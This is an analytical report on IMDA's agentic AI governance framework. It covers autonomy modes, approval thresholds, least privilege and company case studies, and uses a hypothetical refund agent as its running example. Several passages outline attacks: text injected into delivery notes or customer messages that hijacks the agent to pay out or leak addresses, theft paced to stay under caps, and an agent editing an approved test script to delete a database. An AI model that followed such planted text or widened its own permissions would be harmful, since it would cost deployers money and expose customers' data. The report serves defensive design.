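The mode can be changed later, but IMDA suggests that a change in autonomy may require a full governance review, as a change of model may. A shop that wants to drop approvals after three good months should assess the more autonomous agent afresh, because staff were catching its errors during those months.

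### Whether to set autonomy for the agent, the use case or the action

A single autonomy level for the whole agent is easy to communicate. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the maximum level at which an agent can operate with given tools in a given environment. Other developers could then see how the agent was supposed to behave. A developer that added a tool to its agent would have to renew the certificate.

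But a single level of autonomy suits the refund agent badly. If staff must approve every action, they will spend their day approving order lookups, and if they approve none, the agent can pay out S$5,000 as freely as S$5. Setting the level by use case does not help, because both payments belong to the same use case, handling refunds.

Setting autonomy for each action is more precise. Safin and Balta describe a checkpoint, a fixed pause for human review, as lowering the agent's autonomy at that step only. In one of their examples, an agent in a public-sector organisation sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. The designers considered having an expert confirm every email, but dropped that requirement as the classifier became more accurate. The agent now sends a document to an expert only when the classifier's confidence is low, so it has more autonomy with some documents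 than with others. Safin and Balta do not report how often it misdirects documents, so the example shows that the design is possible but not how well it works.

Most of IMDA's modes describe how often a person steps in over a whole job, so they need some adjustment for a single action, where there are fewer possibilities. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a scale that fits better. Its levels include only recommending an action, carrying it out after a person approves, and carrying it out alone within set bounds. Other levels cover agents that only observe and agents that delegate to others.

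Setting autonomy by action has two drawbacks. The deployer must be able to list the actions, so the method doesn't work for computer-use agents. Actions that are harmless individually can also add up to harm. For example, an agent that may pay S$100 without approval can pay the same person fifty times. The deployer should therefore choose a mode for each action and then set limits on the use case as a whole.

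### Settings for the refund agent

If the shop sets its approval threshold at S$100, it could assign the modes as follows:

| Action | Mode | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an order | Agent operates, human observes | The agent can read the current customer's orders, and the system logs each lookup |
| Refund up to S$100 | Agent operates, human observes | Software enforces the SOP, the agent pays, and staff audit a sample |
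| Refund above S$100 | Agent operates, human approves | The payment system holds the money until a clerk approves |
| Deleting a customer record | Agent proposes, human operates | The agent files a request, and a clerk decides and deletes the record |

Reading an order changes nothing, so requiring approval would add delay for little benefit. The main danger is disclosure, which the shop reduces by limiting the agent to one customer's orders at a time.

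If 5 of the 100 daily refunds exceed the S$100 threshold, clerks review 5 cases instead of 100 and can look at each one properly. The threshold does not limit the total, though. An attacker who hijacked the agent could empty the S$200,000 account with 2,000 refunds of S$100. Normal refunds come to about S$4,000 a day, so the shop could also require approval for every further refund once the day's total reaches S$6,000. The attacker would then get at most 60 refunds of S$100 before a person had to step in.

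The payment system should decide when larger refunds need approval. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential, but ordinary code can compare an amount with S$100 every time. The agent can still refer a suspicious S$60 claim to a clerk. If no clerk is available, the refund should wait, since IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the approval process fails.

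Records are rarely deleted, and deletion may be permanent, so preventing the possible damage is worth a clerk's time. Paying refunds also doesn't involve deleting records, which is a good reason not to give the agent a deletion tool at all.

### The objection to full autonomy

Some researchers think no use case justifies full autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), all at Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people rise as users give up control. They rank systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, calls functions, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

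Mitchell and colleagues examine how these levels affect fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, drawing on earlier research, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They accept that more autonomy can bring benefits, such as greater efficiency, but find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They worry most that an agent free to write and run any code could override human control. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by checking other warning systems. They give reasons for keeping people involved but do not measure how much agents' failure rates differ between levels.

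The objection is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. The refund agent can only choose among tools the shop has given it, so it is not fully autonomous even when it pays S$40 without approval. Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous systems of this general kind, which keep some human control.

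The broader claim that risk rises with autonomy still applies to the refund agent, though the usual reply is that narrow tools can keep the risk tolerable. Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of the observer level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but think careful development may be justified in a closed environment where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. Safin and Balta consider high autonomy viable for an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard, because it can't alter any official record. They argue more generally that the less people supervise an agent, the less it should be able to do. This is plausible, but they support it with a qualitative sketch and leave the measurements to future work.

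The reply is weakest for coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues' definition seems to exclude an agent that writes and runs code only within a sandbox, but their table puts any agent that creates and executes new code at the top level. By the table's wording, nobody should build the most autonomous of IMDA's four software engineering agents, which writes and deploys code on its own. IMDA presents it as one possible design and leaves the deployer to assess the risk. A deployer that chooses it cannot rely on a short list of tools for safety, because the agent can write code to do anything its permissions allow.

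## Limits on tools, data and permissions, compared with least privilege

An approval rule controls an action only if the agent can't take the action some other way. If the refund agent could log in to the shop's bank account, it could send refunds above S$100 without the clerk's approval that the payment system requires. A deployer therefore has to limit what an agent can access as well as what it may decide alone. In section 2.1.2 of version 1.5, IMDA tells deployers to give each agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. It calls this least privilege, after a principle used in computer security since the 1970s.

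### Limits on access and impact

IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need a broad web search tool because it already has up-to-date software documentation. The assistant loses little without the tool, and strangers have one fewer way to get text to it. IMDA also suggests dividing agents by business function. If one agent runs the IT helpdesk and another answers questions about pay and leave, the helpdesk agent can't reveal anyone's salary.

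A deployer also has to limit what each tool can do. IMDA advises against letting an agent write to tables in a sensitive database unless the job strictly requires it, and recommends tools that accept only input in a strict format. For example, a refund tool might accept only an order number and an amount, whereas a tool that ran any database command the agent wrote would let the agent do whatever the database account allowed. When a task needs a password, IMDA recommends that the user take over and type it, so the agent never handles it.

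When agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, IMDA recommends that they contact only servers on a trusted list. The protocol sits between the agent and the company's systems, so a deployer can also use it to filter out sensitive data and log every request.

Limiting an agent's area of impact means planning for it to malfunction at some point. IMDA advises deployers to have a way to take agents offline, and to run risky tasks, such as executing code, in self-contained environments with limited access to networks and data. The shop could take its refund agent offline by cancelling the agent's credentials, which would be more reliable than telling the model to stop because the order and payment systems would then refuse its requests.

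### Structural and prompt-layer limits

The shop could write "never refund more than S$100" in the agent's system prompt, but this is a prompt-layer limit, which the model may fail to follow. The shop could instead set the payment system to reject larger refunds, a structural limit that holds whatever the model outputs.

IMDA tells deployers to prefer structural limits, especially for higher-risk actions. Access controls should stop an agent from calling tools it should not use, or restrict how it can call them, such as only to read data. Structural limits are more reliable, and they are also more consistent because, as IMDA notes, different users tend to define prompt-layer safeguards differently. If five teams at the shop each wrote their own instructions about refunds, customers might get five different policies, while one check in the payment system would apply to every customer.

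IMDA makes an exception for risks that fixed rules cannot easily define, such as harmful content, which can take many forms. For these risks, it says model-based safeguards can be the most effective. The payment system can compare an amount with S$100, but no list of forbidden words will identify every email that misleads a customer about their rights. A second model that reads each draft could catch some of these emails but would miss others. IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less reliable.

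A sensible way to combine the two is to let the second model block actions but not override structural limits. Even if an attacker fools both models, the payment system still rejects a refund of S$5,000.

A structural limit enforces whatever rule the deployer sets, even a bad one. If an employee sets the agent's payment limit at S$10,000 instead of S$100, the system will let the agent pay up to S$10,000. Deployers therefore need a way to decide which permissions to enforce, and the usual one is least privilege.

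### Where least privilege comes from

The classic statement of least privilege is in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper in which Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for computers that several people share. Under least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle covers mistakes as well as attacks. It also reduces unintended interactions between privileged programs, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

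"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives the example of an airline whose reservation staff can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the passenger list. If the police ask for the list, the staff have to pass the request to the right level of management, so the restriction also determines who decides whether to release it.

Two of their other principles help put least privilege into practice. Fail-safe defaults mean a program starts with no access and gets only what someone can justify. If the shop forgets to give its agent a permission, the agent fails at its task and somebody notices. If the shop instead starts with full access and forgets to remove a permission, the agent still works normally, and the mistake may stay hidden until an attacker finds it. Complete mediation means the system checks every access. A limit in the refund tool is of little use if the agent can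 also reach the payment database directly.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. When a design violates one, its makers should review it carefully to make sure any problem is accounted for or unimportant. This standard is realistic for agents, since a deployer can rarely prove that it has found the smallest workable set of permissions.

Checking every access does not help if the permissions themselves are wrong. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the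 same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which to use. His solution is a capability, a token that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to change the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

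The refund agent is a deputy of this kind, since it takes requests from customers but pays them with the shop's authority. A customer who gives it somebody else's order number does much the same as the user who named the billing file. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies Hardy's story to agents and also proposes capabilities as the remedy. Semgrep sells security software, so it has an interest in the problem, but the comparison is sound. If anything, agents are easier to confuse than the compiler, because the compiler received the file name separately from its own code, while a language model gets its instructions, the customer's request and any attacker's text in one stream of words.

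Least privilege is now a standard control, listed as AC-6 in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. AC-6 limits users and "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that also describes many AI agents, to the access their assigned tasks require. More specific versions of the control cover logging the use of privileged functions and periodically reviewing whether users still need their privileges.

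NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* applies least privilege to each request. Zero trust assumes that an attacker may already be inside the organisation's network. NIST compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers go through security once and are then trusted throughout the boarding area. Under zero trust, the trusted area should be as small as possible, and permission to use one resource does not automatically extend to another. The refund agent would have to pass one check to read an order and another to pay the refund.

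These checks work less well against a hijacked agent, because it has the genuine agent's identity and permissions. NIST partly addresses this by letting the rules depend on behaviour, including departures from normal use. The payment system might accept one S$90 refund but refuse the fortieth in ten minutes.

### Identity and authorisation

To enforce limits on a particular agent, other systems need a reliable way to identify it, since anyone can type an agent's name into a message. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically. For example, the software that runs the agent could sign each request with a secret key, and a payment system could check the signature.

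If the refund agent had no identity of its own, it might use the store manager's login. The records would then show the manager paying every refund, and the shop couldn't block the agent without also locking out the manager. NIST likewise tells organisations to consider the lack of accountability that comes with shared accounts.

IMDA also wants an agent's identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, so that someone is accountable for what the agent does. If the agent sometimes acts independently and sometimes for a particular user, the organisation should record which it is doing each time. A central system should issue and track every agent's identity and permissions. Otherwise, an agent from an abandoned trial may still have working credentials without anyone noticing.

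IMDA says that, by default, permissions should follow least privilege, cover a defined scope, expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and not be transferable. For example, the refund agent's access to a customer's orders could end with the conversation, so a thief would have little time to use a stolen credential. For organisations that use OpenClaw, CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) gives more detailed controls, such as short-lived tokens from a secure vault and a proxy that checks outbound connections.

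A deployer has less control over an agent it buys. IMDA advises it to ask the vendor for access keys with limited scope, a separate identity token for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If the vendor cannot provide them, the deployer should look for an alternative or limit what the agent is used for, perhaps by denying it access to sensitive data.

Withdrawing a permission can also cause trouble. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that an owner who realises a file is sensitive may not want to let its current user finish, but cutting the user off at once may be very disruptive. If the shop shuts down its agent after it refunds a customer but before it marks the order as refunded, a clerk may refund the customer again. The shop can avoid this by having the payment system record the refund and mark the order in one step.

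### The human-permission ceiling

IMDA adds a rule of thumb that a person should not be able to give an agent more permissions than that person has. Without this limit, a clerk with no access to payroll could ask an agent to read it for them. One of the more specific versions of NIST's AC-6 similarly bars chosen software from running with higher privileges than the person running it. NIST explains that users may otherwise indirectly gain privileges that nobody assigned to them.

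The ceiling is a much weaker limit than least privilege. Suppose the store manager who sets up the refund agent can read every customer's record, see the payroll and make payments from the account holding S$200,000. An agent that inherits all this access stays within the ceiling, because it can do nothing that the manager can't. But it violates least privilege, because refunds don't require access to the payroll or unlimited use of the account.

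An agent that follows both rules gets only permissions that the person has and the task requires. The ceiling sets the first limit, and least privilege sets the second. A manager usually has far more permissions than the task requires, so the ceiling alone excludes very little.

The ceiling is still useful when a task requires something the person is not allowed to have. If the clerk asks an agent to compare everyone's salaries, a deployer who looked only at the task might grant access to the payroll data it requires, but the ceiling would prevent that.

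IMDA recommends both rules, so a deployer who follows all its advice would not let an agent inherit all of an employee's access. But a busy deployer might follow only the ceiling, because connecting an agent through an employee's existing account is convenient and meets the ceiling automatically, while least privilege requires someone to work out what the job needs. The manager's broad access may also have been fairly safe because of the manager's judgment. A manager would be suspicious of a delivery note asking for a S$200,000 refund, while an agent with the same access might pay it.

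It is less clear how to apply the ceiling when an agent serves the public. A shop's customers have no right to pay themselves from its account, so if the customer were the authorising person, the agent could never pay a refund. If the authorising person is the manager, the ceiling is too high to be much use. NIST accepts that software sometimes needs higher privileges than its users have.

Hardy's distinction between sources of authority suggests a solution. The agent could look up orders with the customer's authority, which covers only that customer's orders, and pay refunds with a narrow authority of its own. Recording the capacity in which the agent acted, as IMDA suggests, helps the shop investigate afterwards. To prevent the mistake, however, the order system has to check whose authority the agent is using before returning any data.

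### What the framework adds to least privilege

These limits address a problem that OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks, calls "excessive agency". *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a language model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model malfunction. OWASP traces it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy.

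The refund agent would have excessive functionality if it had a tool for deleting customer records. It would have excessive permissions if it could refund any customer's order when it only needed to refund the current customer's, and excessive autonomy if it could pay S$5,000 without approval. Least privilege covers functionality and permissions. "Least agency" extends the idea to autonomy, so an agent also gets no more freedom to act alone than its job requires. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for Android developers, recommends both strict limits on tools and permissions and human approval for high-impact operations.

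IMDA likewise adopts least privilege and goes beyond it:

| | Least privilege and related security principles | IMDA's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Only what the job requires | Only the tools and data the task requires |
| Default | No access until someone grants it | Least privilege, with denial of new actions that no approval policy covers |
| Duration | Access for each session, with periodic reviews | Permissions that expire after a set time or session |
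| Acting for someone else | Capabilities, or no higher privileges than the user has | No permissions beyond the authorising person's own |
| Choice of task | Takes the job as given | Asks whether an agent should do the job |
| Autonomy | Restricts access, and sometimes requires a second person | Also restricts how the agent plans and when it can act alone |
| Reversibility | Not part of the test for access | Affects the risk assessment and the need for approval |

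Least privilege can justify broad access if the job is broad. If the shop asked an agent to "manage the business", the agent could arguably need the payroll, the bank account and every customer's record. IMDA's advice to assess the use case first gives the shop a reason to reject or divide the job before listing permissions.

Agents with the same permissions can carry very different risks, depending on how autonomous they are and whether their actions can be reversed. A payment tool is more dangerous when the agent can use it without a clerk's approval. Permission to write may cover both drafting an email and sending it, and a sent email is hard to undo.

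These additions have some precedent in security. Under separation of privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, a lock should need two keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. NIST describes a form of this in which two authorised people must approve a command. Human approval of an agent's actions applies the same idea, with the agent's request as one key and the person's approval as the other. IMDA's contribution is to ask deployers to consider access, approval and the choice of task together before launch.

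### Needs that nobody knows in advance

Least privilege assumes that somebody can work out what a job requires. For an ordinary payroll program, an engineer can read the code and list the files it uses. But an agent plans some of its steps as it works, so the deployer's list of what it needs may be incomplete. For example, a refund agent might need the courier's tracking data when a customer complains that a parcel never arrived, but the deployer might not have thought to include it.

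Giving the agent broad access from the start would avoid such problems but abandon least privilege. IMDA instead recommends explicit escalation paths, through which an agent can obtain further permissions. The shop's agent could request access to the tracking data for one parcel, and software could grant it if the parcel belongs to the current customer. The permission would expire when the conversation ends.

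The agent must not be able to approve its own request. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that finding out whether a user could ever open a file requires checking the user's current access, whether the user can change the file's permissions, and whether the user can change who is allowed to change them. By the same reasoning, an agent that can grant itself a permission effectively already has it.

Escalation also takes up people's time. If a clerk gets thirty requests a day for tracking data, the clerk will probably start approving them without looking, and the shop would do better to give the agent standing permission to read that data. IMDA doesn't say when a deployer should make that change. The shop could use its logs to decide, adding permissions that the agent often requests for good reason and removing those it never uses. NIST's periodic reviews serve a similar purpose. However, a log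 records only what the agent used, which may be more than it needed.

### Fixed scopes and shared agents

Even when a deployer knows what permissions an agent needs, its authorisation system may not be able to express them. IMDA says current systems typically use predefined scopes, while agents in more complex settings need fine-grained permissions that change with the context, risk and task. For example, the scope "may issue refunds" does not limit the agent to a S$40 refund on one order for the current customer.

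NIST's catalogue already covers changing permissions during operation, which it calls dynamic privilege management. For example, a system might reduce a user's privileges outside normal working hours or revoke them before the session ends. IMDA is right that agents need more flexible permissions, but NIST leaves each organisation to specify how it will change them, so a deployer still has to design the rules.

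Flexible rules can themselves cause errors. Hardy recalls that each time Tymshare added a rule to let programs open more files, it made some secure programs insecure, and each time it added a restriction, it broke legitimate programs. The final rule for opening a file needed at least fourteen logical "ands" and "ors". A shop that made refund permissions depend on the hour, the product, the customer's history and the agent's confidence could easily end up with rules that nobody fully understood. The shop may do better with a few simple limits, even if they sometimes delay an honest refund.

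IMDA notes that current authentication systems are usually designed for a single individual and have difficulty with an agent that acts for users with different permissions. If an agent serves both a manager and a clerk and always holds the permissions of both, the clerk can use it to read what only the manager should see. To prevent this, the agent needs to handle each request with only the permissions of the person who made it. Its memory also needs to be separated by user, or the agent could repeat to the clerk something it learned while working for the manager.

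For a fuller account of these problems, IMDA refers deployers to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper from OpenID, which develops standards for online identity. IMDA also described several solutions under development in May 2026. Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud were extending their identity systems to agents, and the Model Context Protocol had incorporated OAuth 2.1, a standard way for a user to give one application limited access to another. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had proposed a framework for agents' identities and access. These efforts help systems recognise an agent and check its permissions, but a deployer still has to decide what those permissions should be. IMDA offers its own rules as best practices to use while these solutions are being developed.

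### Agents that create other agents

An agent can divide its work among sub-agents, which may create more of their own. IMDA lists this as another case that current identity systems handle badly. Suppose the refund agent creates a sub-agent to examine photographs of damaged goods. If the sub-agent uses its parent's credentials, it can also pay refunds, which its job does not require. The shop's records would not show which of the two made a payment.

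IMDA's rule is that permissions should not be transferable, so the sub-agent needs its own. The central system that issues identities could give the sub-agent access to only the photographs for one order. NIST describes a strict version of this rule, called mandatory access control, in which a program cannot grant its privileges to another program or pass on the information it has read.

The human-permission ceiling only partly solves the problem. It prevents a sub-agent from getting more access than the person who authorised the work, but that person may be the store manager, who may have more access than the sub-agent needs. A better rule would give a sub-agent only the permissions its own task requires, and never more than the agent that created it has. IMDA's advice on authorisation comes close to this rule but does not state it.

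IMDA allows an agent's identity to be tied to a supervising agent, which makes sense for tracing what happened. But a supervising agent can't answer to a customer or a court, so the chain of accountability has to end with a person or department.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

Least privilege can also fail when the agent needs every permission it has. Refunds require the agent to read orders, read customers' messages and send emails, so a deployer who checked each permission separately would approve all three. Together they let an attacker write a message that makes the agent email other customers' addresses to the attacker. Removing any one of the three would prevent this leak, because the agent would have no private data to reveal, no attacker's text to follow or no way to send the data.

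This is an old problem in security. Saltzer and Schroeder use "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. They also describe ADEPT, a system that tracked the secrecy level of everything used to create a file and automatically gave the file the highest level it found. Taint tracing works similarly, but follows untrusted data instead of secret data.

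IMDA gives deployers several ways to deal with dangerous combinations but does not prohibit them. Taint tracing can reveal the path from a customer's message to an email. Dividing work among agents can separate the permissions. IMDA recommends limits on shared memory and that agents communicate in structured formats, because free text can carry unintended instructions from one agent to another. Without these precautions, dividing the work might achieve little, because an agent that read an attacker's message could pass the instruction to the agent that sends emails.

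For example, the shop could use one agent to read customers' messages and another to handle refunds. The first agent would pass on only an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list, such as "damaged" or "not delivered". An attacker might still trick it into choosing the wrong reason, but could not use it to send the second agent an instruction to reveal addresses. The shop would lose some flexibility, since the list would not fit every complaint.

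A simpler solution is to limit which private data the agent can read. The agent keeps all three kinds of permission, but if it can see only the current customer's orders and can email only the address on those orders, an attacker who takes over the conversation can obtain only that customer's information. This works only if the order system reliably identifies the customer, so the shop also has to protect customers' accounts.

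### The refund agent's permissions

The shop can now write a list of permissions to go with the approval rules it chose earlier. It starts with no access and adds only what refunds require:

| Permission | Limit | How the shop enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Only the current customer's, until the conversation ends, and never card numbers | The order system checks each request against the customer's login |
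| Read the returns policy | No changes | The agent's account is read-only |
| Pay refunds | No more than the customer paid, and only to the original payment method | The payment system looks up the order itself |
| Pay without approval | Up to S$100 per refund, until the day's refunds reach S$6,000 | The payment system keeps the total and sends further refunds to a clerk |
| Send emails | Only to the address on the order | The email tool fills in the address |
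| Anything else | No access | The agent has no tool or credentials for it |

The agent gives the payment system an order number and an amount, and the payment system finds the card, so the agent never chooses who gets the money. The attacker who ordered a cheap item and wrote a S$200,000 refund into the delivery notes could therefore recover at most the price of the item. The same limit guards against the agent adding a zero to the amount by mistake.

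IMDA's case study of Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes a similar limit for a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director declares a maximum for the total bank transfer, based on salaries plus a margin, and hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authority. The refund shop's S$6,000 limit also includes a margin, as its normal daily total is S$4,000.

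The daily limit is useful even though the other checks should stop most thefts, because one of those checks might have a fault. If an attacker got around the rule on payment methods, the daily limit would cut the largest possible loss in a day from S$200,000 to S$6,000, as long as the clerks didn't approve the attacker's further requests.

The two caps do not make the agent more accurate. The expected loss from ordinary errors stays at S$14,600 a year, and a misread returns policy could still cost S$4,000 in a day because that is below the S$6,000 limit. To reduce those losses, the shop has to test the agent, improve its instructions or check more of its work.

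The expected loss shows little of the benefit of the caps. If the chance of a theft remains 1% a year and the shop stops it on the first day, the expected loss from theft falls from S$2,000 a year to S$60. But the total expected loss, including ordinary errors, falls by only about 12%, from S$16,600 to S$14,660.

The caps can also delay legitimate refunds. On the Monday after a big sale, refunds might reach the S$6,000 daily limit by mid-afternoon, and the remaining customers would have to wait for a clerk. An attacker could cause the same delay by using up the day's limit. The shop could raise the limit before busy periods, but a person should make that change, and the agent should not have permission to make it.

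A patient attacker could also stay within the limit. If normal refunds come to S$4,000 a day, the attacker could steal another S$2,000 a day without pushing the total over S$6,000, and would have taken S$200,000 after 100 days. Neither cap would reveal the theft. If the shop checked its refunds against returned goods and confirmed complaints once a week, it could discover the theft after losing about S$14,000.

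## What organisations that published their deployments did

Version 1.5, which IMDA issued in May 2026, includes 14 case studies from companies and public agencies. Seven mainly describe how an organisation limits what its agents can reach or decide. In these seven, the organisations describe their own systems, and some sell the product in question. Six days before issuing version 1.5, IMDA published a longer case study on OpenClaw that collects advice from organisations that had experimented with it.

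### Sorting work by risk

Dayos, a Singapore company, sells an agent platform called Hero that automates back-office work. It used Hero to replace its own ServiceNow system, which had handled IT requests from staff. The new agent reads every request and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

Before launch, Dayos asked three questions about each type of request: how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The answers put each type into one of three tiers:

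| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user confirms; no engineer takes part |
| 2: moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
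| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

The third question covers something IMDA's ten risk factors leave out. If an action finishes in a fraction of a second and nobody can judge its effects beforehand, an approval step is a formality, and the deployer would do better to bar the action. IMDA gives neither the scores nor the cut-offs between tiers, so another company could use the questions but would have to set both itself.

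One of the boundaries Dayos set is unclear. The agent handles "access requests" alone but may not make "permission modifications", although granting someone access usually means changing their permissions. Dayos may mean that the agent can give an employee the standard access for their job but can't change what that access includes, though IMDA doesn't mention this distinction. A deployer that copied the tiers would need a more precise rule, such as a list of the access that each job title may receive automatically.

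Password resets are also less reversible than they appear in the table. Changing a password back is easy, but an attacker who gets a new password by posing as an employee can copy files before anyone notices. Asking the user to confirm gives no protection, because the user is the attacker. The agent would need a reliable way to check who is asking, and the case study describes none.

Dayos relies on audits to catch errors in Tier 1. A reviewer examines a sample of the agent's actions "biweekly", presumably every two weeks. If the agent handles 300 such requests in a fortnight and gets 3 wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has only about a 42% chance of seeing any of the errors. The reviewer also works from the agent's reasoning and confidence score, and IMDA warns elsewhere in version 1.5 that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. Comparing each action with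 the original request would be safer.

In a press release about the case study, Dayos (2026) adds that controls on the tools stop unauthorised calls regardless of the agent's reasoning. That would make the ban on Tier 3 a structural limit.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts whole agents, instead of types of task, into five levels of agency. The levels take into account an agent's actions and permissions, the data it uses and how closely people oversee it, and they determine how much review the agent gets. Agents at the lower levels go through a light process, those in the middle go through MSD's established AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's enterprise architecture reviewers, with testing where appropriate.

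This reserves scarce reviewers for the agents that need them most. But a single level combines factors that IMDA keeps separate. An agent with wide access and close supervision could get the same level as one with narrow access and no supervision, even though the first might need some tools removed and the second might need more approvals.

MSD considers monitoring insufficient for agents at its highest levels of autonomy. It wants software at the gateway that agents' requests pass through to enforce policy while the agents run. In May 2026 MSD was still building this software and intended to finish it before allowing the higher levels. That order is sensible, but MSD has so far published only a plan for those agents.

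### Agents that draft while people decide

Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to draft source-of-wealth memos, which explain how a client came by their money and help the bank guard against money laundering. The agents read documents such as tax filings, company reports and property records, then write a draft that follows the bank's guidelines.

OCBC limits each agent to a narrow task, such as extracting figures, drafting or checking. The agent runs only when a predefined workflow triggers it, and it makes no decisions about credit, risk or whether to accept a client. According to Bank of Singapore (2025), a relationship manager gathers and uploads the documents, then reviews and refines the draft, and internal review teams assess it afterwards.

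These limits prevent an agent from accepting a money launderer as a client, but it can still write a convincing memo that is wrong. If it overlooks a company that the client owns, a manager who reads only the draft can't notice the omission. The bank says the tool has substantially improved accuracy but publishes no error rate for the agents or for the managers who used to write the memos.

OCBC does publish a figure for speed, saying the work now takes one hour instead of 10 days. However, its 2025 annual report, *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data*, says tasks used to take "up to 10 days", while OCBC (2026) gives 10 days as the former average. If 10 days was the maximum, the typical saving is smaller.

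Some of the time saved may also come from less thorough review. A manager who edits a finished draft may not know the client's papers as well as one who spent days reading them. IMDA suggests that deployers track how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take, since few changes and quick approvals can be signs of rubber-stamping. OCBC does not report its override rate or review times.

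OCBC's accounts also differ on how much the agents do unprompted. The case study lists "no self-initiation of actions" among the limits, but OCBC's annual report says the agent "independently initiates and coordinates tasks". The bank repeated this wording in July 2026, after IMDA had published the case study. Both descriptions could be true if the manager's upload starts the workflow and the agent then chooses the steps within it. A deployer copying the design would need to know whether this is how it works, because IMDA treats an agent that defines its own workflow as more likely to make mistakes.

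The annual report also describes an agent that uses past inputs to refine its behaviour, which the case study does not mention. An agent that changes like this may no longer match the risk assessment it passed. If it remembers clients' finances to do this, it also has the persistent memory that IMDA says increases the risk of a leak.

### Coding assistants and tired approvers

Coding assistants are harder to confine than a drafting tool, because they can write and run new code. Tencent's assistant, CodeBuddy, asks its user for permission according to the type of action:

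| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files and directory listings | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, which lasts for the session |
| Run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) | Approval, which lasts permanently for that project or command |
| Fetch material from the network | Approval |
| Use an outside tool server | Rules that allow, ask or deny, with a trust check on first use |

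The permanent approvals for shell commands seem to conflict with IMDA's own advice that an agent's authority should generally expire after a set time or session. They also last longer than approvals for editing files, which is odd because a shell command can edit files and do much more.

Suppose a developer permanently approves the command that runs a project's tests. Months later, the agent gets permission to edit files for one session and changes the test script to delete a database. The agent can then run the script under the old approval because the command is the same, even though the developer never agreed to what it now does.

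Tencent chose this design to avoid wearing users out with approval requests. It also monitors commands in real time and asks again if one looks suspicious, even if the user has approved the pattern before. In its example, a user has approved a command that fetches a page of documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file. That change is visible in the command's text, but monitoring might well miss the altered test script, because the text of that command stays the same.

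CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In one example, it describes a database backup command as read-only because the original database stays unchanged. But the command also writes a complete second copy of the data to disk. The explanation mentions the copy, but a user who sees "read-only" may not check who can open it.

Users and organisations can relax or tighten the defaults for each project. Tencent suggests looser settings for prototypes and stricter ones for projects with access to passwords or live systems. The protection therefore depends on how accurately users judge the risk of their own projects.

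GovTech limited who could use its coding assistants, and on which systems, before it widened access. It introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the assistants, and only on systems that held less data and were not critical infrastructure. The assistants could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol.

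Meanwhile GovTech prepared for wider use by setting up central logging, trying out a way for developers to reach approved tool servers from a sandbox, and having testers attack the safeguards. The second phase was beginning when IMDA published the case study. GovTech planned to admit developers in other agencies, then vendors and contractors. It would introduce outside tools separately, starting with the design program Figma, and offer them to its own developers first.

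A gradual rollout limits damage while the deployer learns, but the deployer learns only about the conditions the rollout has allowed. Running an assistant for six months without outside tool servers can't show the deployer how it will react to a malicious server. GovTech mentions early problems, such as network settings, but gives no count of errors, blocked actions or security incidents in the first phase.

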